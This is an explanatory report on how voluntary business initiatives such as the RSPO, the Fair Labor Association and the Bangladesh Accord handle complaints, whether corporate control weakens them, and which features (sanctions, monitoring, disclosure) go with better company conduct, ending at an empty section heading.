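For their 2023 study, Harrison and Wielga looked for every international initiative with a grievance mechanism and found 26. Twenty published nothing about the complaints they received. Of the remaining six, the sugar initiative Bonsucro had considered only one complaint. The table shows what happened to human rights complaints at the other five, up to 2020 or 2021. The Fair Wear Foundation, like the Fair Labor Association, works with clothing brands.

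| | RSPO | FSC | Fair Labor Association | Fair Wear Foundation | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 39 | 8 | 66 | 433 | 2,027 |
| Outside the mechanism's scope | 1 | Not reported | 22 | 33 | 1,067 |
| Settled | 11 | 1 | 3 | 38 | 249 |
| Rejected or dropped | 16 | 1 | 16 | 119 | 301 |
| Upheld | 11 | 6 | 25 | 243 | 410 |
| Upheld, with some remedy reported | 1 | 0 | 17 | 206 | 410 |
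| Average duration in months | 22.4 | 17.2 | 8.4 | 6.9 | Not reported |

Success rates are hard to calculate because settlement terms are usually confidential. Counting none of the settlements as remedies gives a lower bound, and counting all of them gives an upper bound. Among complaints within each mechanism's scope, the share that ended in a remedy was between 3% and 32% at the RSPO, 39% and 45% at the Fair Labor Association, 52% and 61% at Fair Wear, and 43% and 69% at the Accord. If the reported remedies are real, the three clothing mechanisms did better than the RSPO even when all of its settlements and none of theirs are counted as remedies.

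Harrison and Wielga could verify only some of those remedies. The Accord and Fair Wear kept complainants' names secret because workers feared reprisals, so the researchers had to rely on the organizations' own determinations. For the Fair Labor Association, they spoke to complainants or other informed people about 19 of the 25 upheld complaints, and found that 11 had led to some remedy. For the other six, they had to rely on the association's account.

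"Some remedy" can also fall far short of what people were owed. When a factory in Guatemala closed, it reportedly paid its workers less than 10% of what it owed them. After the Fair Labor Association and others intervened, payments from Gap and Hanesbrands brought the total to nearly 50%, but the workers got nothing for the time they had spent waiting. In the Dominican Republic, a factory rehired six workers it had fired for trying to form a union. Less than a year later, the workers complained that it was still hostile to union members, and the dispute went on for years. Harrison and Wielga concluded that they could not reliably say how many remedies were effective, because the answer could change depending on when they asked.

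The six mechanisms may also be unusually good ones, because an organization with a poor record has more reason to keep its cases secret.

### A village in Peru

In December 2015 the indigenous Shipibo community of Santa Clara de Uchunya, in the Peruvian Amazon, complained to the RSPO about one of its members, Plantaciones de Pucallpa. The complaint alleged that the company had illegally acquired the community's land and cleared forest without permits. In April 2016 the complaints panel ordered the company to stop work temporarily.

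The company resigned from the RSPO on 12 October, days before the panel was due to give its final judgment. The company said in its letter that it had disposed of all its palm oil estates, according to *Melka group company in Peru withdraws from RSPO* (2016) by Forest Peoples Programme, one of the groups that had brought the complaint. The panel then stopped processing the complaint.

The panel eventually concluded that the company had broken the RSPO's rules while it was a member and had cleared more than 5,000 hectares of forest, EnviroNews Nigeria reports. But more than a year after the company resigned, FECONAU (2017), an indigenous federation that had joined the complaint, noted that the panel had published findings only on deforestation, not on the community's land rights. By then the RSPO could not have made the company return any land.

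The community also complained about OLPESA, a mill it said had bought fruit from the disputed plantation. In Forest Peoples Programme's *Are human rights abusing plantations hiding in RSPO supply chain*, the community's chief says the RSPO's actions had "yet to have any effect in our community." But the complaints may have helped with legal action. Wielga and Harrison mention a case in Peru, apparently this one, in which an RSPO ruling served as evidence before the Constitutional Court and in a request for a criminal investigation.

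Other companies have escaped in similar ways. Of the 11 complaints that the RSPO upheld in the 2023 study, two ended when the company quit and two, including the Peruvian one, ended when the company sold the plantation to a non-member. The panel suspended the companies in two more cases, and one company later complied and returned. The FSC expelled the company in all six of the complaints it upheld. One of them, the Danzer Group, rejoined after changing its practices and making some amends. Expulsion keeps companies that break the rules out of an initiative, but it also ends whatever influence the initiative had over them.

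In a statement carried by Scoop, campaign groups proposed that the RSPO bar members from leaving while a complaint is open. They also wanted each member to deposit a bond that affected communities could claim if the company ignored a ruling. The bond is more promising, because the RSPO would already hold the money when a company tried to leave. But it would make joining more expensive, and growers with land disputes might stay out.

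A company's ownership structure can also help it avoid providing a remedy. In December 2025 an RSPO appeals panel found that First Resources, a palm oil company, had broken transparency rules. But the panel declined to treat four linked companies as part of the same group, because it thought the evidence did not prove that First Resources controlled them. Forest Peoples Programme argues in *Why the RSPO’s Latest Appeals Decision* that the rules cover companies with the same ultimate owner, and that the decision encourages firms to split up their operations.

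### Palm oil complaints in Indonesia

Most communities never get as far as a ruling. Afrizal and colleagues studied 150 conflicts between Indonesian communities and palm oil companies, 64 of which involved members of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO). Communities tried to complain to the RSPO in 17 of those 64 and managed to register a complaint in 11. They asked local politicians and officials to mediate much more often.

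Paperwork was one obstacle. The village of Pondok Damar wanted a company to return 600 hectares, and the RSPO asked its farmers' organization for map coordinates and proof of formal registration. The organization was not registered, which can be complicated and expensive to do in such a remote area. The RSPO closed the case when the organization missed the 30-day deadline.

The RSPO was more patient with companies. In a case against PT MAS, it repeatedly asked the company for documents showing that villagers had agreed to hand over their land. The company never produced them, and its owner sold the plantation while the complaint was open. The case was still pending in March 2020, more than seven years after the villagers filed it. Such delays favor the company, which can keep harvesting while the villagers have neither land nor compensation.

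The RSPO's own records show better results. They list 85 complaints from Indonesia between 2009 and 2020, of which 65 had an outcome. In 25 of those, the two sides reached an agreement or the company addressed the complaint after the panel told it to. The RSPO dismissed another 26, including 15 because the complainants had not answered a request or had not appealed against an interim decision.

But the RSPO sometimes closed a case once a company had promised to act. It monitored these promises for only six months, generally by reading the company's reports. In the village of Biru Maju, a company agreed in 2016 to provide new oil palm plots in exchange for land it had taken. The plots turned out to be in an official forest zone where planting legally required a permit. Five years later the villagers still did not have the plots, although the RSPO had closed the case and the company's parent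 had publicized the agreement.

Afrizal and colleagues traced 11 registered complaints. Only one, from the Kapa community in West Sumatra, had ended in a solution that satisfied local leaders and was being carried out by the company. Two were still open. The sample is small, but it suggests that the 25 favorable outcomes in the RSPO's records include some unkept promises. An earlier study by Macdonald and Balaton-Chrimes, summarized in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Complaints System of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO)* (2016), also found "significant gaps" in the complaints system's ability to resolve individual disputes.

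The RSPO has since paid for a review of its procedures. The Remedy Project's *Complaints and Appeals Procedures (CAP) 2017 Recommendations Report* (2025) recommends time limits for every stage, a pool of independent investigators, and follow-up with complainants to check that they received what they were promised. It also suggests skipping mediation and sending a case straight to a decision if one side has far more information or bargaining power than the other.

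### The auditor who would not sign

People harmed by a bad audit have even fewer options. ECCHR points out that a certification scheme's procedure for workers' complaints about a factory differs from one for dealing with poor audits. A scheme can stop using an auditor, but that does not compensate the people harmed.

In September 2018, survivors of the Ali Enterprises factory fire in Pakistan, along with Pakistani labor groups and European allies, filed a complaint against RINA, which had audited the factory. They filed it with the Italian government office that offers mediation in disputes under the OECD guidelines. RINA denied liability, said it had audited the factory properly, and argued that such a complaint was not the right way to seek compensation.

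Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* gives the complainants' side of what followed. After months of mediation, the Italian office proposed that RINA pay $400,000 to those affected (less than $1,600 for each person killed), meet the families to express sympathy, and improve its auditing. The complainants thought the proposal did not do them full justice but signed it in March 2020. RINA refused to sign, indicating that the payment was the main obstacle. The office could only recommend that the company make a "humanitarian gesture" anyway.

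Unlike the RSPO's Peruvian complaint, this case completed its procedure. The result still depended on the company's consent, because the government office could mediate and make recommendations but could not impose a penalty.

### Complaints under the Accord

The Accord's staff encouraged workers to complain by handing out booklets with a telephone number at meetings of a factory's whole workforce. Between 2016 and 2021, the Accord received more complaints than the other five mechanisms combined, though it covered only one country.

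More than half of the complaints were outside the Accord's scope because they did not concern health and safety. The Accord interpreted health and safety fairly broadly, so a worker could complain about unpaid sick leave or about punishment for reporting a fire hazard. It upheld 410 of the 711 complaints it decided (58%) and reported a remedy for all 410. Outsiders could not check this, which is a reason for some caution, but an official told Harrison and Wielga that the Accord confirmed with complainants that they had received the remedy.

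The threat of losing the Accord's brands as customers probably made factories more willing to comply. But Fair Wear, whose members had signed no binding contract, reported a remedy in 57% of the complaints it decided, so binding terms don't seem necessary to get a remedy from a factory.

They may matter more when the complaint is about a brand, as in the two Accord arbitrations that ended in settlements. Plantaciones de Pucallpa escaped the RSPO by resigning, but a company normally can't escape a contract claim that way. Two cases are too few to show how reliable arbitration is, but the settlements contrast clearly with RINA's refusal.

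### If the courts are closed

Defenders of these mechanisms argue that critics compare them with an ideal court, while many complainants have no working court. Good evidence supports this. Afrizal and colleagues report that Indonesian courts have been very ineffective at resolving palm oil conflicts. Union representatives in Turkey and India told Harrison and Wielga that their national courts and labor ministries were not receptive, and praised the Fair Labor Association as an alternative. Nearly all the people who had complained to the association said they would do so again, including some who had received no satisfactory remedy.

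Complaints can also prevent harm. IIED, a research institute, calls the RSPO's procedure a valuable but far from perfect tool and says communities can realistically hope for a temporary freeze on planting while they negotiate. In Liberia, the company Equatorial Palm Oil stopped at the edge of a community's land after an RSPO ruling, mapped the boundary with the villagers and promised not to enter without their consent. This is the only RSPO remedy in Harrison and Wielga's data. Villagers later said that the company had tried to get around the promise by approaching people with no authority to speak for them, and that complainants who worked on the plantation had lost their jobs.

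The argument is weaker for private settlements. At one Indonesian plantation, the RSPO's panel found child labor and improper deductions from wages. It closed the case after the company and the union settled, and the public record doesn't show what the workers got. Even a small settlement may be worth having, but a poor community facing a large company may accept a bad one because it can't wait for a better one.

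No study has compared complainants with similar people who did not complain, so nobody knows how many would have got their wages or land back anyway. Most complainants to the RSPO and the Fair Labor Association also had support from a union or campaign group. The association received no complaints from China and few from Vietnam, both large clothing producers without independent unions.

### Why some complaints succeed

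Harrison and Wielga attribute the better results in clothing mainly to who the complaint is about. At the Accord, Fair Wear and the Fair Labor Association, workers complain about a factory that supplies the initiative's members. The factory has to listen because it needs their orders. At the RSPO, the FSC and Bonsucro, people complain about a member, which can leave if a remedy would cost more than membership is worth. The company in Bonsucro's only case left after the first complaint and later rejoined. When the complainants filed again, Bonsucro rejected the case because the alleged evictions had happened before the company became a member.

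This explanation is convincing, but the two groups also handle different kinds of complaint. Paying one worker's overdue wages is cheap, while returning several hundred hectares could threaten a plantation's business. Land cases also tend to depend on old and disputed documents, which helps explain why they take longer. Some of the gap would probably remain even if palm oil growers could not leave the RSPO.

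Expert help made a difference in the Kapa case, the only one of the Indonesian cases in which villagers appealed against an interim decision. Staff from Forest Peoples Programme helped them appeal and found weaknesses in the panel's reasoning. The appeal led the RSPO to commission an independent study of the community's customary rights and to arrange mediation.

Like a factory audit, a complaint that targets only the factory leaves out any part the brand's own purchasing played in the harm. Harrison and Wielga mention a formal system for investigating the brand's role at only one of the three clothing mechanisms, Fair Wear, and they say its effectiveness still needs study.

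## Who controls these initiatives, and does it weaken them?

Palm oil growers can quit the RSPO when a ruling would cost them too much, and complaints to clothing initiatives usually target the factory rather than the brand. Critics see both as signs of capture, meaning that the companies an initiative should oversee control its rules or enforcement. Good evidence shows that initiatives require little of their most powerful members. It is much less clear that company control is the reason, or that initiatives with less company control change corporate behavior more.

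### The argument for capture

The argument that corporate influence weakens these initiatives rests on several claims, each of which needs its own evidence. Companies help fund an initiative, so it can't afford to lose many of them. Their representatives can block proposals they dislike, and if a costly rule passes anyway, the companies can leave. Standards and enforcement therefore settle at whatever the companies will accept.

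| Claim | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Funding gives companies influence | Records of an initiative giving way for fear of losing their fees |
| Companies can block rules | Voting rules that require their consent, and reforms that failed because they withheld it |
| Companies can escape rules by leaving | Members that quit when they face a costly ruling |
| Standards and enforcement are weaker as a result | Stricter rules and better conduct at similar initiatives where companies have less control |

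Companies have left initiatives to avoid rulings, as Plantaciones de Pucallpa did in Peru. Companies also help fund initiatives. The Fair Labor Association's member companies, for instance, pay dues based on the size of their supply chains. Dues give an initiative a motive to please companies, but they don't prove that it gave in to them.

### Who sits on the boards

MSI Integrity, which began in 2010 as a project of Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, has gathered the most data on how initiatives make decisions. Its 2020 review of 40 initiatives drew on ten years of work, including interviews with hundreds of people and more than 1,500 pages of the initiatives' procedures and policies. It relied mainly on public documents, arguing that bodies doing a regulator's work should publish enough for outsiders to judge them. It also invited all 40 initiatives to check its data. MSI Integrity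 acknowledges that documenting the effects of 40 initiatives on the ground was well beyond its capacity, so the review provides much stronger evidence about their rules than about their results.

Among the initiatives that disclose who sits on their main decision-making body, 98% include both industry and civil society, and 40% include governments. Only 13% include affected populations, such as workers or people living near a mine, and none gives them a majority. Bennett (2017), in *Who Governs Socially-Oriented Voluntary Sustainability Standards?*, similarly found that at most a quarter of 33 standards organizations have constitutions that guarantee votes or seats to the farmers, artisans and workers who make the certified products.

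Campaign groups often speak for these people instead, but may have little contact with them. MSI Integrity interviewed almost 120 workers and residents near member companies in the Philippines, Nigeria and Cameroon. Its director, Amelia Evans, recalls in MSI Integrity's *The Limitations of Ethical Certification and the Power of Employee Ownership* that most knew little or nothing about the initiatives meant to protect them.

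Leaving out workers doesn't necessarily give companies control. In the 2017 catalogue by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, civil society had the most seats on 42% of the boards and industry on 37%. The boards where industry had the most seats were more lopsided, and on three of them it had at least four times as many as any other group: the toy industry's ICTI Care Process, the RSPO, and the Program for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, the FSC's main competitor. None of the three required each group to approve a decision separately, which would have given civil society a veto despite its few seats.

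Even where seats are evenly divided, the voting rules can favor companies. All the initiatives in MSI Integrity's database decide by majority or consensus, so campaign groups generally need some companies' support to pass a reform. A consensus rule also lets campaign groups block changes that would weaken the standard, but that helps only if the standard is already strict, so the founding negotiations matter a great deal. In *Rethinking MSIs*, Tweedie and Giannini (a co-founder of MSI Integrity) point out that many initiatives began after a scandal and invited the companies responsible to help design them. Companies can also outlast their opponents, because reform takes years of technical meetings that a small organization from a poor country can seldom afford to attend.

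### What the standards leave out

If companies shape the rules to suit themselves, the rules should be most lenient where members would have to pay. MSI Integrity's findings on standards fit this prediction. Of the eight prominent supply-chain initiatives it examined, only two explicitly recognize that brands need to purchase responsibly. More than half encourage or mention a living wage, but only one requires employers to pay it by a fixed deadline. Certification schemes also often leave producers to bear the whole cost of meeting the standard.

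In a summary for Scholars Strategy Network, Anner argues that companies gain legitimacy by enforcing basic rules on wages, hours and safety, whereas unions limit managers' control and do nothing for a brand's image. If so, programs that companies influence would look harder for unpaid overtime than for union-busting. Anner explored this idea by coding 805 of the Fair Labor Association's factory audits from 2002 to 2010. If audits report little union-busting, they can't fully show whether company influence is the reason, because a short visit is also a poor way to learn why a factory fired an organizer.

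The soy moratorium suggests that companies will accept strict rules when somebody else bears most of the cost. Traders sat on the working group, but the farmers subject to the ban did not. This is still a form of company control, but the moratorium saved a lot of forest.

The RSPO is harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the argument. It had one of the most industry-heavy boards in the 2017 catalogue, yet in 2018 it tightened its rules on clearing forest. Industry at the RSPO includes growers as well as consumer brands and retailers, which may want stricter rules for growers so that campaigners don't target their products.

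Nobody has compared similar initiatives with different degrees of company control, which would settle whether that control weakens enforcement. The closest case is Bangladesh, where unions shared control of the Accord and companies ran the Alliance themselves. But the two programs' repair records are not comparable, so they are not evidence either way.

### The verdict and the replies

In Harvard International Human Rights Clinic's *Clinic-incubated org documents systemic failure of business and human rights tool*, Evans describes multistakeholder initiatives as "captured and dominated by corporations." MSI Integrity concluded that the "grand experiment has failed," meaning that the initiatives do not hold companies accountable, protect people from abuse or give victims an effective remedy. It still thinks they are useful for learning, dialogue and building trust, and can do good as long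 as their corporate members genuinely want to change. To protect people from abuse, it wants binding regulation and, beyond that, businesses that workers and communities own and govern.

Giannini, co-director of the Harvard International Human Rights Clinic, shares that verdict, but the clinic also published a reply by Bennett Freeman. Freeman led the talks that produced the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights and served on the boards of three other initiatives. Freeman describes the four as imperfect responses to problems that governments could not or would not solve, and argues that they set a minimum that laws could later reinforce and expanded what people then thought possible.

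Freeman has an obvious stake in the question but concedes that the Fair Labor Association had no trade unions on its board, that the Voluntary Principles lacked outside transparency and accountability, and that governments periodically harassed the anti-corruption activists taking part in the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI).

Other initiatives made similar replies. The Fair Labor Association's *Statement on the Not Fit-For-Purpose report* objects to the "faulty premise" that such bodies are a permanent substitute for government. The Ethical Trading Initiative accepted many of the criticisms but noted that the label covers a wide range of organizations. Judy Gearhart, a former programs director at Social Accountability International, agrees that the review should have distinguished more between types of initiative. But writing for the Harvard International Human Rights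 Clinic, she calls most initiatives a weak stopgap and prefers enforceable brand agreements.

*Response to MSI Integrity report*, by ISEAL, an association of sustainability standards, cites more than 700 studies of the effects of standards and similar tools. The number of studies is little evidence of how well the standards work, and strong causal evidence is scarce even for forest certification. ISEAL itself accepts that standards alone can do only so much for human rights.

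MSI Integrity's criticisms about who votes and whether standards cover purchasing are well supported, because the initiatives' documents show both. A review of written rules cannot establish that all 40 initiatives failed. Good evaluations can show whether a particular initiative changed conduct, but their results differ too much to support one verdict on the whole field.

Whether the alternative was no rule at all depends on the case. Governments had not agreed on binding international rules for forests when the FSC began, so Freeman's defense is plausible there. It is weaker for cocoa, because the industry offered its pledge just after the House voted for a labeling measure.

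The two sides also judge the initiatives by different standards. MSI Integrity asks whether people's rights are secure, while the defenders ask whether things are better than they would have been without the initiatives. No data can show which question matters more, but the initiatives have invited the stricter standard because more than three-quarters of them use words such as "sustainable," "fair" or "responsible" in their name or mission.

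### When campaign groups walk out

Campaign groups can leave too, and several have. Amnesty International helped to write the Voluntary Principles in 2000 and left in May 2013. It said it had been concerned for years that the initiative had no robust system for holding member companies accountable (Amnesty International, 2013). Four years later, the initiative still had no independent monitoring and relied on members to report on themselves. Freeman was still criticizing its weak accountability in 2020.

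Global Witness had a similar experience with the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme against "blood diamonds" that it had helped to found. It left in December 2011. The immediate cause, according to Campbell's *Global Witness Leaves Kimberley Process*, was the scheme's approval of diamond sales from Zimbabwe's Marange fields, where the government had committed abuses against illegal miners. The trade magazine JCK reported that other campaign groups then planned a stricter parallel scheme, the Cleaner Diamond Initiative. But the departure led to little reform in the Kimberley Process. Amnesty International noted that the published part of its reform plans for 2018 was nearly identical to its 2012–13 agenda.

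In that case, Global Witness blamed the governments that run the scheme, most of which showed no interest in reform. Companies were not the main obstacle. Corporate votes also had little to do with a dispute in the British branch of the EITI, which ten organizations, including Oxfam and Transparency International UK, quit in September 2017. They objected to a decision to give one civil society group special status over the others (Global Witness 2017).

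Campaign groups have less leverage than companies when they threaten to leave an initiative. A company that leaves is no longer bound by the rules. A campaign group loses its votes, and can only hope that losing its good name will hurt the initiative. MSI Integrity thinks the recent withdrawal of campaign groups has let corporate interests dominate the field even more.

### Do voluntary schemes displace laws?

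An initiative could do harm even if it slightly improved its members' conduct, by persuading people that a law was unnecessary. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Companies' voluntary environmental programs, even relatively modest ones, made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. Broad membership helped the soy moratorium work, but it may also make an industry's weak pledge more effective at preventing a law.

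By contrast, two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) found that when companies announced they were adopting practices such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, public support for laws requiring those practices could increase. The effect depended on people's political views.

These findings are compatible because the laws differed. Malhotra and colleagues compared a modest program with a much tougher rule, so the program could look like an adequate substitute. In Dana and Nadler's studies, the law would have required what some companies were already doing, and their example may have shown people that the practice was affordable. A weak pledge may therefore undermine support for a strong law, while a strong pledge may build support for requiring all companies to follow it. However, both sets of experiments measured opinions, and legislatures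 also respond to lobbying, scandals and elections.

Whether the government was likely to act also matters. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) uses a mathematical model to show that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. In the model, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott when no regulator is active, and activists gain, but if there is an active regulator, companies do so to forestall public rules, and activists lose. Cocoa resembles the second situation, since the industry's pledge took the place of legislation.

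Disclosure of payments by oil and mining companies is the clearest case of a voluntary norm entering law. The EITI had asked companies and governments to disclose these payments since the early 2000s. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the US Congress told the securities regulator to make listed companies disclose them, and to follow the EITI's guidelines where practicable in deciding which payments count. The voluntary scheme did not prevent the law, and it supplied some of the law's content. But companies that accept a voluntary norm may still resist a binding version of it. The oil industry's trade association fought the new requirement, a court threw out the regulator's first rule in 2013, and Congress repealed the second in 2017.

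Other examples are more ambiguous. US regulation eventually required much of what Responsible Care did, but possibly for reasons unrelated to the code. The European Union's conflict minerals rules give voluntary schemes a legal role, but that doesn't show that the schemes led to the rules. In Mato Grosso, the success of the soy moratorium provoked a law against it.

Initiatives could push harder for legislation. Gearhart observes that initiatives monitoring supply chains have been largely silent on legal reform, though the Fair Labor Association says it has always pushed for stronger labor laws. Voluntary standards can also be written into law in ways that protect companies from liability. In 2020 Evans warned that a proposed European law would limit a company's liability if it followed recognized industry standards. The due diligence directive that the EU adopted in 2024 did not go that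 far, and companies in such initiatives could still face liability under it.

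## Which design features go with better conduct?

Monitoring, sanctions and transparency might each influence how far members choose to keep their promises, whoever controls the initiative. The evidence is strongest for sanctions, especially a large customer's threat to stop buying. Outside monitoring seems to help a little, and publishing results seems to help mainly when somebody is ready to act on them. Pressure from regulators and campaigners also matters, though an initiative cannot supply it itself.

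Comparisons across many programs suggest that stricter rules improve conduct. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programs and found that those with more rigorous internal rules did more to improve members' environmental performance, and that members' financial performance improved too. Another meta-analysis, in the dissertation *Voluntary Regulation of the Environment*, found that differences in program design can explain why 20 years of studies reached conflicting conclusions.

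A program may outperform a lax one and still improve conduct only a little. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, reviewed evaluations of voluntary environmental programs in rich and developing countries. When researchers could detect an effect, it was generally small. Researchers also cannot tell from an overall score for rigor which of a program's rules improved conduct.

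### Monitoring by outsiders

A company may gain a better reputation as soon as it joins a program, and if nobody checks, it can keep that reputation without changing anything. Outside verification makes this riskier. Potoski and Prakash add that some companies break environmental rules deliberately, while others don't know what the rules require. They expected ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, to help with both, because its compulsory outside audits should discourage deliberate violations and its procedures direct managers to the causes of accidental ones.

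*Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* tested the standard on thousands of US manufacturing facilities. Cleaner companies were more likely to adopt it, and they improved further afterward. Earlier evaluations of programs without outside verification had much less favorable results. But the improvement may be slight. Coglianese and Nash report that in Potoski and Prakash's study, certified facilities spent on average only one week less out of compliance with regulations than other facilities.

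ISO 14001 differs from unverified programs in many ways besides verification, so the comparison can't show that the audits caused the difference. Responsible Care is a better test because it added certification to an existing code. Certification had no significant effect on emissions or accidents, but the auditors checked only management systems, not conduct.

Other certification schemes have a mixed record. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* identified 37 relevant studies, but only 14 used methods likely to give credible results. Six of those 14 found environmental or socioeconomic benefits. So outside verification does not guarantee improvement.

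Weak checking can do harm by letting poor performers pass as good ones. The EPA's National Environmental Performance Track recognized facilities as environmental leaders and promised them less scrutiny from inspectors. The agency's inspector general later found that some of these facilities had more regulatory violations and toxic releases than their sector's average. Many facilities had also failed to meet the commitments they made when they joined.

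### Expulsion and its limits

Monitoring gives a company little reason to change if nothing happens when the company fails to comply. The threat of a penalty could improve members' conduct and discourage companies that don't intend to comply from joining. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, explains why expulsion is the main penalty available to trade associations. Antitrust law prevents them from organizing boycotts of competitors, fines would probably attract the attention of antitrust regulators, and a member can escape any punishment by leaving.

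Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association codes, using data on more than 4,000 US companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. At least one code tended to attract companies that polluted more, while another tended to attract cleaner ones. Only the codes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that did not comply.

Lenox rightly presents the link to expulsion as speculation. With only four codes in different industries, almost any other difference between them could explain the pattern. The finding also covers only which companies joined, not what they did afterward. A code that attracts only clean companies gives customers useful information, but it may not reduce pollution.

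The chemical distributors' association has enforced its code by expelling members. Nash reports that it ended three companies' memberships in 1995 because they refused to take part in a review of their environmental policies, and later ended nine more because the companies refused on-site audits. Responsible Care's association, by contrast, says it never expelled any members. However, the distributors' association expelled these companies for refusing inspection, which is easier to establish than poor environmental performance.

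The distributors also had a commercial reason to be strict. Chemical manufacturers had begun auditing them under Responsible Care, and many distributors wanted one shared audit to replace each supplier's separate demands. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners, though nobody had yet tested whether the distributors' code improved the environment.

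The United Nations Global Compact, which encourages companies to adopt socially responsible policies, is at the other extreme. *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash 2014) describes it as relying mainly on norms and learning to keep members from shirking, an approach that resembles the hopeful theory behind Responsible Care. A related article, *The United Nations global compact*, concludes that the Compact had not shown it could produce across-the-board improvements beyond what its members would have made anyway. The article attributes this kind of failure to the program's rules and expresses hope that the UN can change them.

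### When Gap threatened to stop buying

Gap's suppliers provide a much better test because the clothing retailer changed its sanctions while keeping most of its audit system the same. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) followed 1,366 supplier factories in 33 countries from 2010 to 2019.

Until 2016, factories that failed Gap's annual labor audit got advice, a plan for correcting their violations and closer follow-up. Gap rarely stopped buying from them. From mid-2016, failing factories still got this help, but the managers who placed Gap's orders also warned them that Gap might stop buying if they failed again. Gap then began to drop failing factories more often, especially those that failed twice in a row.

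Amengual and Distelhorst used regression discontinuity to compare factories just below the pass mark with factories just above it. These factories are nearly alike except that one group failed, so if their next audit scores differ, failing is the likely cause. Comparing all the factories that failed with all those that passed would be misleading, because the worst factories differ from the rest in many ways.

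The method would not work if managers could arrange to pass by a single point. That would be very difficult at Gap, whose scoring system covers more than 700 kinds of violation and deducts extra points for repeated ones. Auditors learn the score only after they return to the office and enter their findings into a computer. The researchers also found no unusual cluster of factories just above the pass mark.

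The table shows the estimated effect of failing on a factory's score at the next audit, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| | Help only (2010–14) | Help and threats (mid-2016 to 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| All factories | −1.2 points (−4.0 to 1.6) | +11.6 points (2.8 to 20.4) |
| Newer suppliers | −0.4 (−4.2 to 3.5) | +3.8 (−10.8 to 18.4) |
| Longer-term suppliers | −1.6 (−5.0 to 1.8) | +25.9 (9.6 to 42.3) |
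| Independent audits only | −4.3 (−14.8 to 6.2) | +29.3 (5.5 to 53.1) |

Without threats, failing made no detectable difference. The range for all factories rules out a gain of more than 1.6 points, about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is evidence that failing had little or no benefit. Once Gap threatened to stop buying, failing raised the next score by about 0.8 standard deviations and made a factory 22 percentage points more likely to pass.

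Factories might have learned to hide violations better instead of correcting them. The independent audits in the last row of the table are a partial check on this. They came from Better Work, a program of the ILO and the World Bank's International Finance Corporation that all garment exporters in Cambodia must join. Its auditors arrive unannounced and generally do not know exactly how buyers grade factories. The auditors also recorded an improvement, but its size is very uncertain because the estimate is based on only 38 factory audits.

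The comparison between the two periods is weaker evidence than the result within each one. Gap changed its scoring system in 2015, so the points in the two columns are not quite equivalent. Data from 2015 to mid-2016, after the scoring change but before the threats, give an effect close to zero. But the confidence interval, −19.6 to 15.1 points, is too wide to tell us much. Amengual and Distelhorst interviewed Gap's managers, who described the threats as the only major change in the consequences of a failed audit.

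The improvement also had limits. After the threats began, violations at the average failing factory fell from 21.6 to 16.3 by its next audit, and the most serious violations fell from 0.8 to 0.2. Some of that drop is probably due to chance, since a factory that fails on an unusually bad day will tend to do better next time. The researchers expect most factories to stop improving once they pass and the threat is gone.

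Gap also has more leverage than most buyers. It often buys more than a third of a factory's estimated output, and half of its suppliers had worked with it for more than six years. In Bangladesh, buyer-supplier relationships lasted only two years on average. A factory that expects to lose a customer soon has less reason to spend money on keeping it, which fits the small and uncertain effect on Gap's newer suppliers.

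### The case for cooperation

Many researchers and companies believe that buyers get better results by helping factories than by punishing them. Managers may not know how to cut overtime, for example, and they may hide problems from a buyer that threatens them. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016), in *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, found some support for this in thousands of audits from 66 countries. Suppliers were more likely to improve when buyers took a cooperative approach to monitoring and when auditors were highly trained. Training made more difference when the buyer was cooperative.

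These are associations, and buyers that cooperate with their suppliers may also choose suppliers that are more willing to improve. Even if cooperation caused the improvement, that would not contradict Gap's results. Gap's experience suggests that help alone is not enough for factories near the pass mark, but it does not show that threats alone would have worked, because Gap kept advising failing factories after it began to threaten them.

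### Making results public

If outsiders can see how each company performs, customers can avoid the worst performers and campaigners can target them. Lenox points out that without this information, campaigners may target a company because it is large and visible, even if it is cleaner than its competitors. Companies then have less reason to improve.

Initiatives have often kept the most useful information private. Nash found that no US trade association in the early 2000s required members to publish the results of outside checks on their compliance with its code. The company being checked usually owned the report and decided who could read it. Even the chemical distributors' association, which said publicly that it had ended some memberships, would not name the companies.

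There is some evidence that press scrutiny improves conduct. Toffel, Short and Ouellet, cited by Hugill and colleagues, found that factories complied better with buyers' codes in countries with a freer press. Local reporters and campaign groups can tell international groups about abuses, and those groups can pressure the brands. But countries with a free press may also have stronger unions or more honest inspectors, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of publicity.

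The soy moratorium also supports this, since it saved little forest where nobody could tell who had cleared the land. Buyers had already agreed to refuse soy from newly cleared land, so identifying who had cleared it led directly to a penalty. Responsible Care had no such penalty, and its members did not cut their pollution faster than other companies, even though their toxic releases were already on a public register. The register may have put pressure on both groups, which this comparison would miss, but it did not make members keep their additional promise.

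Disclosure can also mislead if companies choose what to disclose. The US Department of Energy ran a voluntary registry in which companies reported cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. According to Coglianese and Nash, some participants reported reductions while their emissions were increasing, and the department did not monitor them closely enough to prevent this. A company could do this by reporting a project that cut emissions and leaving out the rest of its business. Disclosure is much more informative when all companies must report the same figures.

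### Pressure from outside the program

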